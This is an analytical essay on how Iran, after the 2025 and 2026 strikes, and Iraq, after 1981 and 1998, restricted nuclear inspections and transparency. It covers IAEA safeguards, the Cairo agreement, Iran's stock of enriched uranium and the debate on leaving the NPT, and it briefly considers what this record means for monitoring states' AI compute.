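# Cutting off inspections and transparency after an attack

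## What do inspections show, and how can a state cut them back?

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that Iran had not let inspectors into those sites since. By November 2026, international inspectors had been unable for about 17 months to check a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium in Iran. Any state whose strategic programme is attacked can respond in this way, whether or not it can also hit back. It can turn inspectors away, stop reporting what it owns, or leave the agreement that requires inspections and reports. Each of these steps curtails verification, which means checking, by inspection, instruments or remote observation, that a state is doing what it declared or promised.

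### The agency and its agreements

The inspectors in Iran work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna with a 35-nation Board of Governors and a director general, Rafael Grossi. Its safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectorate is small for the job, since an issue of the IAEA's Bulletin put the core group it regularly sends into the field at about 275 people, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

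The duty to admit inspectors comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards.

Each of those other members then concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, so the state cannot choose which plants to include. Iran's agreement has been in force since 1974.

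These agreements work best for checking what a state has declared. The Additional Protocol, a separate legal document whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, helps the agency look for what a state has left out. A state that accepts it must supply information on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and must open any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two. The IAEA counted 138 states with both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force in June 2025. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and stopped applying it provisionally in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). So inspectors could already see less in Iran four years before the bombing, and the attack did not cause all of the gaps in what they can see today.

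### What each method shows

Checking starts from a declaration, a state's formal account of its facilities, materials or equipment. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must list all its nuclear material and facilities and hand over design information. The IAEA then verifies that the lists are correct and complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

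A declaration gives inspectors a claim to test, but it is of little use until they test it. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant is nevertheless on the agency's list of 22 declared Iranian facilities.

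Under the original rule on declaring new nuclear plants, a state had to give the IAEA design information 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. A stricter version from 1992, known as modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the stricter version in February 2021, which the IAEA regards as a breach of a legal obligation. As a result, the agency has lacked early information about several planned reactors.

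On-site inspectors check the state's declaration against the material itself. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, they audit a plant's operating records, compare them with the state's reports, measure the inventory and take environmental samples. They collect most of these samples by wiping cloth across walls and equipment. Laboratories can find micrometre-sized particles on the cloth and measure their isotopic composition, which can reveal past as well as present work.

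Why do inspectors have to be there in person? Suppose an operator takes uranium out of some containers and leaves the books alone. The paperwork still adds up. The IAEA's safeguards glossary is blunt about this case: the only way to detect the theft is to measure the containers. Inspectors need not measure them all, though. If a store holds N containers, and a diverter would have to empty D of them to get the amount that worries the agency, then the number to measure is roughly

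n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is willing to accept. Take an invented store of 200 containers with 5 kg in each, and let 25 kg be the worrying amount. Then D is 5, and to hold the chance of a miss to 10 per cent the inspectors must measure 74 containers. The formula ignores measurement error. It also supposes that the inspectors can draw their sample from the whole store. If the host keeps one hall shut, the sample supports no conclusion at all about that hall, however carefully the inspectors measure everything outside it.

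Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A tamper-indicating seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements around it. Combined with an earlier measurement, they give the IAEA "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken, checkable record of where monitored items are and what has happened to them. Much of this equipment still depends on inspectors coming back to check it, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Some devices send encrypted data directly to the agency, but they are in the host state's buildings, and the host can switch them off.

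National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote systems that a state uses to collect information about another state without its help. The IAEA has none. It buys commercial satellite images and accepts information that governments volunteer, including what they gathered by national technical means.

Satellite images can show traffic and damage at a nuclear site, but not the quantity or enrichment of material inside a tunnel. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency responded to the traffic by asking for a visit. In March, after further American and Israeli attacks, images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz.

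Of these methods, only remote observation needs no host cooperation, meaning access, data or equipment that the monitored state must supply. The host can stop the others whenever it wants. Stopping them is some evidence of a problem, because the IAEA's glossary lists denial of access as an example of a possible anomaly, a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. But refusal alone does not show whether a state is hiding a bomb programme or fears that inspectors' findings will guide the next air raid, since it would refuse in much the same way in either case.

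### Degrees of curtailment

A state can cut back verification by degrees, and the steps below are listed roughly from mildest to most severe. States do not work through them one at a time, and Iran has had several in effect at once.

A host can **delay** inspections by neither agreeing to them nor finally refusing. Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that Grossi was confident in June 2026 that inspections would come. In November he told the board that the only inspections of the previous quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The host risks little by delaying, because others can seldom point to a particular day on which it broke its word. A host can also delay paperwork. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a report on the damaged facilities and their material "without delay", but the IAEA had not received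 one a year after the strikes.

A state can admit inspectors case by case, so that each visit needs a new political decision. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced such a policy in July 2025, according to JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*. A new law required the Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection, as Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog IAEA* reported. Inspectors can still see a good deal under such a policy, but they can't choose the time and place, so they lose most of the value of a surprise visit.

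**Refusal at damaged sites.** The host lets inspectors into undamaged sites but not into the bombed ones. Araghchi cited the dangers of unexploded munitions and of spreading radioactive material. These reasons are hard to dispute in the first weeks or months after a bombing, and the attacking state created the hazard. Refusing access also keeps inspectors away from the places where the old records are least reliable. Seven of the Iranian facilities affected by the June 2025 strikes had held declared nuclear material.

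**Removing cameras** can do more lasting harm than refusing a visit. If the seals and cameras keep working, inspectors who arrive six months late can reconstruct much of what they missed, but if the cameras are gone, nobody can film those months afterwards. Iran shows how long such a gap can last, although the cause there was a wider loss of access. In February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2026, it could give no information about how many centrifuges Iran had.

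**Suspension by law.** Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* reports that the law bans new cameras, inspectors' access and reporting. A law is harder to reverse than an official's refusal, and it lets a government tell inspectors that it has no choice. It may still not predict how much access inspectors get. In November 2025, with the law in force, Grossi told the board that inspectors had already carried out inspections at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Although the law was on paper the harshest step Iran had taken, the agency saw more that autumn than it did a year later under the same law.

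**Withdrawal from the treaty** aims to end a state's obligation, whereas suspension leaves it in place, at least in the IAEA's view, and the dispute is then over the state's failure to meet it. Iran has been careful about this distinction. The day after the president signed the law, Araghchi wrote that Iran remained committed to the NPT and to its safeguards agreement, as The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reported. In June 2026 the IAEA still described that agreement as in force.

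### Leaving, being refused, and the end of an agreement

News reports often say that inspections "ended" after an attack, which can mean that the inspectors left for their own safety, that the host would not let them back in, or that the host quit the agreement. The remedy differs in each case. In the first, the fighting has to stop. In the second, the host has to change its mind. In the third, the parties need a new legal basis before anyone can demand a visit.

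Accounts differ on whether Iran expelled the inspectors. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, writes that Iran "expelled" them on 4 July 2025. The IAEA says it stopped work when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. The IAEA is the better source on its own decision, which by its dating came before the Iranian law, so Iran only had to keep the inspectors from returning.

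It is harder to tell when an absence for safety has become a refusal. A workable test is whether the inspectorate has said it is ready to go and has asked for a particular visit, and how the host replied. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA asked for access to the Isfahan tunnels and to the enrichment plant that Iran had declared in June 2025, whose exact location the agency had never learned. Iran answered the same day by repeating its earlier position that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Twelve days later the agency offered to begin examining the plant's design elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Rubble and live munitions at Isfahan would not prevent a meeting there, but by September the agency had still not been able to review the design information, according to *Implementation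 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The four governments concede in that statement that safety concerns had affected inspections, but add that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason still kept inspectors out. The United States bombed the sites and has an obvious interest in blaming Tehran, so its signature adds little credibility. The dated letters are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Iran was refusing access. They do not show that Iran's fear of further attack was a pretext. Ten days after the offer of a meeting in Tehran, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its work in Iran for a second time.

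### The question for AI

Governments that come to regard advanced AI as a strategic programme may one day ask each other for similar assurances. They would then need to count compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centers) that developers use to train and run AI models. A state might declare its data centers and let a rival or an international body monitor them. If someone then bombed or sabotaged one, would the attacked state stop declaring and switch the monitors off? What could its rivals still find out, and what would each side lose? There is no known case of an AI power breaking such an arrangement with a rival after an attack, so any answer has to rely on the nuclear record and on technical work about what monitoring could measure. The nuclear comparison is uncertain because a finished computation may leave nothing like the physical evidence that enriched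 uranium does. Uranium has a weight and an isotopic composition, and handling it leaves particles that an inspector can swipe off a wall years later.

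## What happened to inspections in Iran after June 2025?

### What Iran had closed before the bombing

Iran began closing parts of its nuclear programme to inspectors more than four years before the June 2025 bombing, and an attack contributed to that decision too. On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. The killing sped up a bill that was already before parliament, which passed it within a week. The law ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, and to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless sanctions on Iran's banks and oil ended within about two months. The United States had restored those sanctions after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

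The sanctions stayed in place, so on 23 February 2021 the government carried out the law. Since then Iran has sent no updated declarations under the protocol and inspectors have made no visits under it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran did agree to leave some cameras running, provided it kept the recordings.

That compromise ran into trouble within months. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts, destroying one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaging another. Iran removed all four, and Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to prepare the attack, a suggestion the IAEA thought absurd. Iran did not let the agency install replacements until December, so for about six months no camera recorded what the workshop made.

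Iran's largest removal of cameras was a response to a diplomatic vote, not an attack. In June 2022 the IAEA's board voted 30 to 2 to criticise Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took out 27 cameras. Similarly, in February 2006 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the board reported it to the UN Security Council. Any use of Iran as evidence of how states behave after an attack has to account for its habit of also cutting access after diplomats vote against it.

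### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted any nuclear material. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day.

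The board had recorded its doubts before the bombing began. But on 12 June the agency could still visit Iran's known enrichment plants and count the uranium in them. It lost that access after the attack.

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to its 3 September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has not told the agency where the material is.

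After the law of 2 July suspended cooperation, Iran and the agency spent the summer arguing over terms. Iran sent a draft on 14 August under which the agency would request each visit to an undamaged facility case by case. For damaged facilities, Iran would deliver a report within a month of the two sides agreeing on the new arrangement, and they would negotiate access only after that report. Grossi answered that the existing safeguards agreement still applied and that nobody could suspend it.

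Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report of 12 November, sets out the terms. The agency would give advance notice of inspections at undamaged facilities, as it had before the war. Iran would report on the damaged facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time", and technical staff would review how to inspect each facility. Under these terms, Iran dropped its demand to approve each visit and promised the report without waiting for a further deal.

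The agency tested the agreement at once, giving notice on 10 and 11 September of inspections at four facilities in Tehran and of seven more inspections at Isfahan. Iran allowed it into only the Tehran Research Reactor. After a letter of complaint in October, inspectors got into all four Tehran facilities. Iran pointed out in November that the agency had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August, and argued that engagement would bring more. It added that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council, which amounted to the same case-by-case rule as before.

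The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement let any participant restore earlier UN sanctions without a veto, a procedure known as snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in late August 2025, and six older resolutions applied again from 28 September. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel) and heavy-water work, and to let the IAEA verify the suspension. Iran considers their return "null and void". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials also announced that the Cairo agreement was void but did not formally notify the agency. Meanwhile, inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities.

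Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November. That day, the board passed a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, requiring Grossi to report on Iran's uranium before every quarterly meeting. Iran wrote to him the same day that it regarded the agreement as terminated, and the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the resolution "illegal and unjustified". The bombing had made the agreement necessary, but Iran cancelled it over sanctions and the board's vote, when its nuclear sites were not being bombed.

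### The 440.9 kilograms

The dispute matters so much because Iran had enriched some of its uranium to as much as 60 per cent. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever produced such material, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of it, out of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in all. Most of the total was at 5 per cent or less, the range that power reactors use.

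The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as its benchmark for one bomb. At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times that amount. The figure of ten weapons in news reports comes from this calculation, and it assumes that Iran can enrich the material further and that all of it survived.

Even the starting figure is partly an estimate. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency calculated the other 8 kg from information Iran supplied and the plants' past operating records. The agency aims to check this kind of material every month, so at the end of July 2025 it was already telling Iran that a check was overdue. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. By September the agency believed that more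 than 200 kg remained at one site, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). It has not been able to say with any confidence where the rest is. Iranian officials say the damage to Natanz and Fordow stopped enrichment altogether, but nobody outside Iran can confirm this.

### A second war and a referral

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran by letter that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran replied on 2 February that threats of attack made normal inspections untenable, and that removing the threats "would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". Iran was also considering the agency's request to visit two remaining places that the strikes had missed. Inspectors visited both in mid-February, according to the IAEA's report of 27 February, *NPT Safeguards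 Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the parties planned technical discussions in Vienna for the week beginning 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA again stopped its work in the country.

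In March and April, Iran told the agency about attacks on Natanz, the Bushehr power plant site and a heavy-water plant at Khondab. It still sent no information about the condition of its nuclear material.

In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The board passed another resolution that month, telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. But in September EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, regretted that the agency had carried out no inspections in the previous quarter because Iran had not given access.

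On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The same three had opposed the resolution of November 2025, when 12 members abstained. The board's membership had not changed, so a net four members had moved from abstaining to voting in favour. The board reported the same breach it had found the day before the bombing began. According to the September statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the agency's rules required a referral after that finding, but the board had put it off for more than a year to give Iran time.

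Iran had promised to retaliate, but three days after the vote on sending its case to the Security Council, it let inspectors into Bushehr for a visit that lasted until 15 September. In October, Grossi asked the Council for immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia and China, which had just voted against sending the case, can veto any action by the Council.

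### Which sites inspectors could enter

The strikes of June 2025 hit eight of Iran's 22 declared facilities, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and did not hit 13. The remaining one is the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has ever entered. No inspector has entered any of the eight since the strikes. The agency's reports and later statements to its board show that inspectors had intermittent access to the other 13.

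| Period | What opened it | Undamaged facilities that inspectors visited |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Israel attacks | None |
| 27 August to mid-November 2025 | Inspectors return to Bushehr | 7 of 13: three at Bushehr, four in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Inspectors travel to Isfahan | 5 more: four at Isfahan, one at Karaj |
| 28 February to early June 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | Bushehr only |
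| Early June to early September 2026 | US–Iran memorandum and a new board resolution | None |
| September to November 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | Bushehr only |

By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities. The other was a power plant in the early stages of construction, which contained no nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) states that Bushehr is the only facility the agency has inspected "since last June". That is true only if "last June" means June 2026, because the agency's own reports show that it inspected other facilities after the June 2025 bombing.

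The thirteen undamaged facilities are mostly reactors, laboratories and a waste store. The struck facilities include all the known enrichment plants and those that stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in the Isfahan tunnels. Inspectors could therefore visit twelve of the thirteen undamaged facilities and still learn nothing about the material that worried them.

Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, during the second war, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors were still back on 1 June, so an attack evidently does not by itself make Iran close a site. The reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, and Iran reveals very little by letting inspectors check it.

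In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the Isfahan enrichment plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", without saying where it was or whether it had contained uranium. Reuters reported in November that diplomats believe the plant is somewhere in the tunnel network, but a senior diplomat said that its location remained unknown. The agency wrote that month that it was "increasingly concerned". It has no baseline for the plant, which would be a verified inventory at a known date against which to measure later changes.

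The bombing directly caused inspectors to lose track of the enriched uranium and lose access to the struck facilities. The loss of the Additional Protocol, the missing design information for new reactors, inspectors' lack of information about centrifuge production and the dispute over uranium traces all predate the attacks, and would remain even if Iran opened every bombed site. The attacks' effect on access to the undamaged facilities is harder to judge. After the first war, Iran took eight months to let inspectors into nearly all of them. Nine months into the second, it had let them back into only Bushehr. Being attacked again, in the middle of negotiations, may have hardened Iran's position. But the second war also killed Iran's leader and had not formally ended by November, and the referral may have contributed too, so the Iranian record isn't enough to separate these causes.

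### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iran's main argument is that no one can run normal inspections in a country under threat of attack. In November 2026 it complained to the agency of "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, aimed particularly at nuclear facilities. It said that talks on monitoring could not continue until the root causes were addressed, but affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Grossi had already said in February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats. His answer concerned Iran's legal obligations, which a later section covers, rather than the danger Iran described. Events supported Iran's claim about that danger within four weeks.

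But danger explains less of the restriction on inspections than Iran claims. The threats also existed in the autumn of 2025, when Iran was admitting inspectors to one undamaged facility after another. And since the summer of 2025, the agency has been asking for a written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium, which it could receive without sending inspectors into bombed tunnels.

Fear of leaks would explain the missing report. In a statement to IAEA members on 18 November 2026, which Murphy quoted, Iran said it had no "solid guarantee" that the United States would not use inspection findings for further attacks. The United States sits on the agency's board and receives its reports. The board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to include the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium in those reports. If Iran reported accurately, the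 United States, which bombed Fordow, would learn where to strike next. Iran therefore has a good reason to withhold the report, though it may not be the real reason.

Iran has a specific grievance against the inspectors. On 14 May 2025, after an inspection at Fordow, they took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's office at the site. The pages described part of the plant's interior. The IAEA returned them on 26 May and expressed regret, less than four weeks before the United States bombed Fordow. In August Iran barred the two inspectors involved. The IAEA called that unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the inspectors had not breached confidentiality. There is no evidence that the pages helped the United States, which had known about Fordow for years. Inspectors would now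 be going in to find out where the surviving uranium is, and that information would be much more useful to an attacker.

In the autumn of 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, which gave Iran another argument. Iran raised the offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed that the agency had to keep its work confidential. Iran has a point, since such a reward gives anyone with access to a nuclear site, including inspectors, a motive to talk. The offer may also have been a response to the lack of inspections, since a government has more reason to pay for information it can't get from the IAEA.

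Iranian officials also reject blame for the disruption. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reported on 29 November that Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out inspections under threat while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes. Grossi has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities in general, but Iran wants a condemnation that names the attackers. On the day the bombing began, he told the board that nuclear facilities must not be attacked under any circumstances, and recalled resolutions by the agency's members that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear sites as violations of the UN Charter.

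Eslami's demand for a procedure is weaker. In August 2026 he said inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until a protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions was approved (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Working out how to inspect bombed plants safely would take some negotiation. But the Cairo agreement covered all of Iran's declared facilities, including the damaged ones, and Iran cancelled it before sending the report that would have started the technical work.

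The Western governments responded to all this by accusing Iran of "stonewalling". In their statement to the November board meeting, they repeated their case from September and added that the inspectors had long been ready to return. The IAEA was by then asking for less, and its November report encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return in stages.

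### The debate on leaving the treaty

Members of Iran's parliament have proposed leaving the NPT after nearly every one of these events. Two days after the board's resolution of November 2025, Amir Hayat-Moghaddam, a member of the parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal was "on the table" and that a decision might come by the following Tuesday (Iran International, *Iran weighs NPT withdrawal after IAEA censure*, 2025). Iran was still a member of the treaty after that Tuesday. After the new war began, another member of parliament, Malek Shariati, introduced a bill requiring withdrawal, weeks before the treaty's members met in New York to review it (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026).

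The referral prompted lawmakers to push again for withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By 20 September 2026 they had submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand". Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the country's leadership had made the decision, according to *Fars* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

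Iran's leadership has not decided to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told the German broadcaster DW that Iranians had discussed withdrawal many times but that it had never become government policy. He saw serious legal and political obstacles and no consensus. The parliamentary record is more consistent with his account than with the headlines. In a year that included a second war, the killing of the Supreme Leader and a referral to the Security Council, Iran took none of the formal steps that withdrawal requires. It had less to gain from leaving than the speeches implied, because it was already keeping inspectors away from everything it most wanted to protect while remaining a member.

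The debate has also spread from membership of the treaty to nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument in Iranian society and among those in power in mid-November, even though the US midterm results seemed to make a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

On 7 December 2026 Eslami said there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He added that Iranian expertise would be enough to rebuild the damaged installations.

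## What did Iraq do after the attacks of 1981 and 1998?

After Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq stayed in the NPT and kept admitting IAEA inspectors to its declared nuclear sites while building a secret weapons programme. After the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, Iraq refused to readmit UN weapons inspectors for almost four years, though it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. A rival who judged Iraq by how much access it gave would have underestimated the threat in the 1980s and overestimated it in 2002.

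### Osirak and the secret programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and had first tried to slow the project through diplomatic pressure (*Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, 2004).

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the 1981 raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting and the political push for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was poorly designed for weapons work, and the IAEA later judged that visual checks and fuel accounting would have detected a diversion.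 After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Tuwaitha, and by 1987 Iraq had started work on the weapon itself, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

The strike also arguably bought time. Without the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was a harder and slower route, and by 1990 it had built only four centrifuges. Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the raid point out, but it was the Gulf War of 1991 that stopped it. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and that a coalition would then bomb his nuclear sites. Without that invasion, Iraq might have built a bomb despite the delay.

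Some of the growth in Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981 may have had little to do with Israel. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a US presidential panel under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, dates Iraq's formal pursuit of enrichment to soon after the start of its war with Iran in 1980. A government fighting a larger neighbour has reasons to want a bomb even if no one has raided its reactor. The raid probably made the programme bigger and more secret, but nobody can say how much bigger.

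Iraq did all this as a member of the NPT. IAEA inspectors checked what Iraq declared, and Iraq did not declare its enrichment work, even though some of it took place at Tuwaitha itself. By November 1990 American intelligence agencies had detected no coordinated weapons programme, and they expected no Iraqi bomb before the late 1990s. After the war they learned that the programme had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". The discovery led the IAEA to develop the Additional Protocol. It also left American analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which affected how they read the evidence in 2002.

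### UNSCOM and the end of inspections

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Their inspectors could search sites Iraq had not declared and destroy what they found, and sanctions would stay until Iraq had disarmed.

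From the start, Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's military industries, had documents and equipment moved to hide them from inspectors. After an especially intrusive search in late June 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed its hidden chemical weapons without keeping proper records. Kamil defected in August 1995, and Iraq handed over a large cache of papers, which confirmed that it had been lying.

UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for each type of weapon by subtracting what Iraq had used or destroyed from what it had made or imported. The remainder was unexplained. In July 1998 inspectors found an air force document showing that Iraq had dropped far fewer chemical munitions on Iran in the 1980s than they had thought. That made the unexplained remainder larger, and Iraqi officials would not let them keep the document. UNSCOM reported to the UN in January 1999 that there was no firm basis for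 either side of the biological weapons balance. In September 1998, after seven years of inspections, UNSCOM had no firm evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and Iraq had not given adequate evidence that it did not (Congressional Research Service, 1998).

Iraq steadily restricted UNSCOM's access. It accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, barred its American staff and declared a growing number of "presidential sites" off limits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections, 1991–1998*. Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998. On 31 October, after the Security Council refused to promise that a review of Iraq's record would end sanctions, Iraq also stopped routine monitoring. UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew his staff in November for their safety. Iraq backed down on 14 November, with American and British forces ready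 to strike, and inspectors resumed work four days later.

On 15 December the IAEA told the Council that it had received enough cooperation to do its job, but Butler reported that Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised". Two days before these reports, Washington and London had already ordered their forces to attack on the 16th, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. In Operation Desert Fox, they fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties against more than 100 targets over 70 hours. The targets included palaces, the Republican Guard, air bases and an oil refinery. The Pentagon left out suspected chemical and biological plants to avoid killing civilians. The operation's stated purpose was to "degrade" Iraq's weapons capabilities, but this choice of targets makes it less like the strikes on Osirak or Fordow than that purpose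 suggests.

The inspectors left Iraq before the first missile landed in 1998. Iraq did not expel them in response to the attack, though many people later came to believe it had, and Butler has said that Iraq did not throw them out. EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes* states that they left on the Clinton administration's instructions, while RFE/RL (1998), in a same-day report, said that the UN had decided to withdraw them. Both accounts can be right if the UN ordered the withdrawal after a warning from Washington.

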